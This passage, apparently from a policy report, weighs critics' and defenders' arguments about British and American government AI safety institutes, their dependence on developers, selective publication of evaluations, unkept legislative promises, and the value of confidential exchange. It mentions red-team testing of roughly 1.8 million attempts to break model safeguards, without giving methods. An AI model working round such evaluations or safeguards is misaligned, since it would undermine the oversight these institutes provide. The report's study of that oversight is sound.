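Defenders can answer that companies share more with a body that can't punish them. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI models that don't refuse requests and let it read internal policies, which the company might have been slower to show a regulator. This argument is persuasive when a developer wants help, but it doesn't cover the case that worries the committee, in which the developer and the institute disagree. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the British government would consider making testing before release compulsory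 if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

A related worry is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if companies choose their own evaluators.

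CEPA's article suggests that government institutes can use national security information that companies lack. For example, a biologist with access to secret material on weapons programmes may recognise that an apparently harmless answer supplies the step an attacker was missing. Despite its dependence on the companies, AISI has announced that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. This is only modest evidence of independence, because the announcement did not single out any company.

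The sceptics have stronger evidence for their complaint about selective publication. Raconteur found that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models but published two detailed reports. The evaluations included 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or carry out forbidden tasks. AISI has since published more, including its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, but CEPA reported that it had tested more than 30 frontier models by August 2026. The Indian Express reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In the US, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

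Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how to get a weapons recipe from a chatbot would help people who want to make weapons. AISI has still tried to give the public useful information. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung called it "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the pace of progress in AI. Combined results like these show general trends, but outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular company fixed a particular flaw, which they would need to know to judge a partnership.

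Governments have also failed to act on some of their announcements. While AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, ministers promised to establish it in law and to consult soon on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. There is also no public record of the promised staff exchanges between institutes.

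Governments did better at keeping other promises. ARY News reported in April 2026 that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting, and the Network's guidance appeared in July. Technical staff could write the guidance, whereas ministers must find parliamentary time for a law and accept a dispute with companies.

### The defenders' case

The partnerships' most obvious advantage over treaties and laws is speed. British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, before its weights were public. They could start quickly because anyone could use the model. With an unreleased American model, how quickly they can work depends on the developer and, since 2026, perhaps on a review in Washington.

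Defenders also stress trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CEPA's article appeared in August, weeks before news of the White House request. Bradley may still have been right about the testers, who could have kept exchanging results while political officials restricted access. But a company deciding whether to share its model has to consider those officials too.

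Confidential exchange is a stronger reason to think the partnerships change safety practice. Two governments can discuss a dangerous capability in detail long before they could publish it, and the results that AISI sent to Washington in 2024 show that this has happened at least once. An agreement with a developer wouldn't normally set rules for secrets passing between two states. The public record probably understates what the partnerships achieve, because neither government would be likely to announce, for example, that a British warning had led American officials to repair a weakness in a power grid. The record could equally hide long periods in which the institutes exchanged very little.

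Partners can also avoid doing the same work twice. In 2025 the two institutes worked on different parts of OpenAI's defences, so the company got help with two problems instead of duplicate reports on one. Thurnherr adds that when institutes agree on methods, developers can spend less effort on conflicting demands and more on safety measures. This benefit is incomplete, since OpenAI and Anthropic still complain that British and American tests differ. Some repetition is worthwhile, though, because it can expose mistakes, as it did in the Network's first mathematics test.
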